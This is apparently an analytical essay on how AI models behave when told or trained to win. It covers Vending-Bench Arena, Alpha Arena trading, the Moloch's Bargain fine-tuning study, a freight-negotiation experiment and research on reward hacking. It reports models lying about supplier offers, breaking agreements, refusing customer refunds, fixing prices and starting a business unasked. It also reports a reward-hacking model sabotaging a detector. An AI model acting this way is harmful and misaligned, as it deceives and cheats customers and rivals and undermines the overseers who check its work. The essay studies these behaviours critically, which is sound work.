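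According to TechFeed, Opus 5 broke an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut its prices. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business unasked, and offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. When it bargained with suppliers, it invented better offers from their competitors. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but TechRepublic reports that it later proposed price floors and dividing up the products.

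The number of broken agreements isn't a simple measure of harm. A model that secretly leaves a price cartel deceives its rivals, but its customers pay less. The number also partly reflects how many agreements a model made, since it can only break those it joined. Refused refunds are a clearer case of harm because they directly hurt customers who had paid.

Refusing refunds also gained Opus 5 very little. GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 in refunds per run and still finished ahead. If the two models had similar numbers of faulty items, Opus 5 saved an amount equal to roughly 1.5% of its final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and tokens and that there was no clear penalty.

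### What the instructions asked for

Vending-Bench prompts a model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year. According to TechRepublic, a model's mission in the Arena is to make more money than the other models. These aims can conflict. For example, a trick that costs a model $50 and its rival $200 lowers the model's balance but improves its position against that rival. Claude Opus 4.6 sent rivals to expensive suppliers in February 2026, which served the second aim at least as well as the first.

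A person given such instructions for a board game would probably bluff too. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, an unsigned summary of the results, reports that the models knew they were in a simulation. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs answers that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can do so reliably. The summary also reports that the models behaved worse in the Arena than in the single-player test, which is partly unavoidable because a model without rivals cannot fix prices with anyone.

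The instructions can't explain why some models behaved much better than others. Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid none of the hundreds of refunds that customers requested. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices, paid every refund and made more money, although it joined price cartels. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, the next Claude model, joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and showed none of their deception, but earned less. Its honesty may not be why it earned less, since Anthropic found that it was also bad at coping with agents that tried to exploit it.

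The improvement didn't last. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a June 2026 post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant", and then went ahead.

Andon Labs thinks the rewards in a model's training shape this conduct. That is plausible, because models that behave differently under the same instructions must differ in how their developers built or trained them. But the Arena results can't show which part of the training made the difference.

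Anthropic, however, reported that in its own tests Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among the company's recent models. Both results can be correct, since a model may behave well in a standard audit and badly when it is told to put money first.

### Alpha Arena and real money

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies with borrowed money, in a contest called Alpha Arena. The models received market data, chose their own trades and had the task of maximising their return relative to the risk. Nobody intervened for about 17 days. The results were:

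| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

The models in Alpha Arena traded real money but barely competed with one another, because an account of $10,000 is too small to move the price of bitcoin. Each model would have done about as well if the others hadn't entered, so Alpha Arena was closer to a fixed test in a shared market than to a head-to-head contest.

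The returns are also poor evidence of skill. Investors often describe a trader by the Sharpe ratio, which is the yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly return. Over a period of T years, the trader's expected lead, measured in standard errors, is about

Sharpe ratio × √T

A trader with a ratio of 1, which is good, needs about four years to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for a result that luck doesn't easily explain. After 17 days, the expected effect of skill is only 0.22 standard errors, so the typical effect of chance is almost five times as large.

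The spread of the results supports the same conclusion. The six returns average −28%, with a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. If six equally good traders had results this spread out, the best of them would typically finish 1.27 standard deviations above the average, at about +16%. Qwen's 22% is not far above that. The spread could itself come from differences in skill, but one account per model is not enough to tell.

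Trading habits are easier to measure than returns because a model makes many decisions in 17 days. Gemini made more than 200 trades and Qwen made 43. Each trade incurs a fee, so a model that trades often has to predict well just to break even.

A second season, with American stocks, ran for two weeks in November and December 2025. Eight models took part in four parallel contests with different instructions. An experimental version of Grok won with an average return of about 12%. Four accounts per model give better evidence of skill than one, but each model traded all four in the same market during the same two weeks, so one lucky guess about the market could help it in every contest.

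### Models trained to win an audience

The models in both arenas kept the same weights throughout. In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University studied what happens when winning changes the weights. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

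Each message competed with another for the approval of 20 simulated people. GPT-4o mini played each person from a short character description, and one of the characters was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The models writing the messages had instructions to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the story.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, a model writes two messages about the same product, the audience votes, and the model learns to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it. The loss is

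−log(probability that the model gives to the winning message and its reasoning)

The second method, text feedback, adds a similar term for each audience member's comments. The model therefore also learns to predict what the audience will say, for example that a pitch was vague about the battery. The researchers then tested each model on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and had GPT-4o check the messages for misconduct. The results with text feedback were:

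| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misconduct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
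| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in the campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media rose slightly for both models. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing, although the article gave at least 78.

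The paper's summary makes these changes sound larger by combining results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. The percentages for deception are also relative. A 14% rise from 2.3% to 2.6% means about three more misleading pitches among 1,024.

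A difference of three messages could easily be due to chance. Untrained Qwen's rate of unsupported figures on social media was 1.7% in one set of tests and 2.7% in another, even though an untrained model's messages don't depend on who will judge them. If the messages are treated as independent, Qwen's rise on social media is the only increase in the table that is clearly larger than chance would produce. Nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct got worse, which is some evidence of a real effect. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often while making fewer unsupported claims.

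Most of the sales gain probably came from something other than deception. With text feedback, Llama's win rate in sales contests rose by 5.9 percentage points, while its rate of misrepresentation rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a loss into a win, those pitches would explain only a small part of the gain. For Qwen on social media, the additional unsupported claims could explain at most about two-fifths of the gain.

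### A language model as the customer

Simulated customers never receive the product, so they can't find out that the case isn't silicone, return it or warn other customers. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which might reduce the misconduct. Because a language model wrote the audience's opinions, the audience may also have favoured messages in a style close to the model's own.

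The link between winning and misconduct depended heavily on whom the models had to persuade. When the researchers repeated the training with people defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the gains in wins were mostly larger. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%, but unsupported figures in elections didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%.

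In one part of the experiment, people compared Llama's pitches for 49 products from before and after training. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), so the persuasive skill carried over to people. But at a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the trained model's 49 pitches would contain a misrepresentation, so this test shows little about whether people reward dishonesty.

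### Negotiators trained with and without rivals

Competitive training can also cause problems unrelated to honesty. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) describes a simulated freight market in which shippers look for carriers to move their goods. Nine kinds of negotiating program acted as both shippers and carriers. Every shipper bargained with every carrier for up to 12 turns, and a matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. Shippers preferred the carriers that charged least, and carriers preferred the shippers that paid most.

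Two of the programs were small neural networks that had learned by trial and error. One had trained by itself against a single customer at a time. The other had trained with one or two rivals that wanted the same customer. The results for carriers, with the simplest program for comparison, were:

| Carrier | Found a job in a balanced market | When carriers were scarce | When shippers were scarce | Average earnings when shippers were scarce |
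|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 62% | 84% | 16% | $41 |
| Trained with rivals | 92% | 93% | 92% | $36 |
| Fixed rules, no training | 93% | 93% | 94% | −$62 |

The network trained alone learned to hold out for a high price, which works until a cheaper carrier is available. The network trained with rivals avoided this failure, but that doesn't prove that training with rivals was the reason, since the program with fixed rules found work just as reliably without any training. Even when shippers were scarce, the two networks earned about the same on average, because the one trained alone made about $255 on each job it got, compared with about $40 for the one trained with rivals.

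The network trained with rivals did worse as a shipper. In a balanced market it made an average profit of $788, while the other eight programs made between $1,039 and $1,125. It started by offering about 94% of the most it could pay, and carriers accepted at once.

de Avila-Armenta and colleagues blame a faulty input. The network had an input for how its other negotiations were going, but in training it had no other negotiations, so the input never changed and the network couldn't learn to use it. The researchers kept the input at the same neutral value in the tournament. But the network trained alone had also handled one negotiation at a time, and it made the highest average profit of all shippers in the balanced market.

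The rewards may be a better explanation. Both networks earned between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on the price. Without a deal, the network trained alone got 0, while the other lost 0.5. Suppose a safe offer brings a certain reward of 0.1, and a bold one has an even chance of bringing 0.6 or no deal. The bold offer averages 0.3 for the network trained alone, so it should choose that one, but the other network should choose the safe offer because the bold one averages only 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The researchers reject a different objection, that the reward ignored price, but they didn't retrain the network with other penalties or a working input.

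The researchers also tested nine language models against three of the programs. The language models lost clearly in 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. All nine were open models that are now old, and one failed mainly because it ran too slowly on the researchers' computer.

### Told to win or trained to win

The models in Vending-Bench Arena don't learn from their results. The contest is evidence that a model told to win may act badly while competing in it. Andon Labs could test how much the instructions matter by running the same models with a prompt that asks for an honest profit. If the models then stopped fixing prices, a company could prevent much of the price-fixing by giving better instructions.

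*Moloch's Bargain* is relevant to a different claim, that training a model to win changes it lastingly. The changes were in the weights, and they appeared even though the instructions asked for accuracy. But the researchers tested each model only on the task it had trained for. A sales model that learned to exaggerate may have learned a habit of sales writing or a general disregard for the truth, much as the hiders that locked ramps might have had any of several goals. Asking the same model to summarise a medical article would help to distinguish these possibilities. This would take little computing time, since each training run took only one or two hours on a single chip.

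Price-fixing did appear outside the Arena. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that in Andon Labs' other business simulations, cartels formed in nine of Fable 5's 12 runs and four of Opus 4.8's. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 10% of the time. These simulations were still business tasks, though, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether competitive training affected the result.

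The best evidence that misconduct can spread to unrelated tasks comes from training without opponents. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later that year, Anthropic researchers trained a model on programming tasks where it could get full marks by tricking the tests. Once the model learned to do this, it also misbehaved on other tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting such tricks, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

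When Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that tricking the tests was acceptable, it still learned to trick them, but most of its other misconduct disappeared. A model that learns to bluff in a game where bluffing is allowed may therefore change less than one that learns to deceive customers after being told to be truthful. El and Zou's models were in the second situation, so the lack of tests on other tasks matters more for them than for a model trained to play poker.
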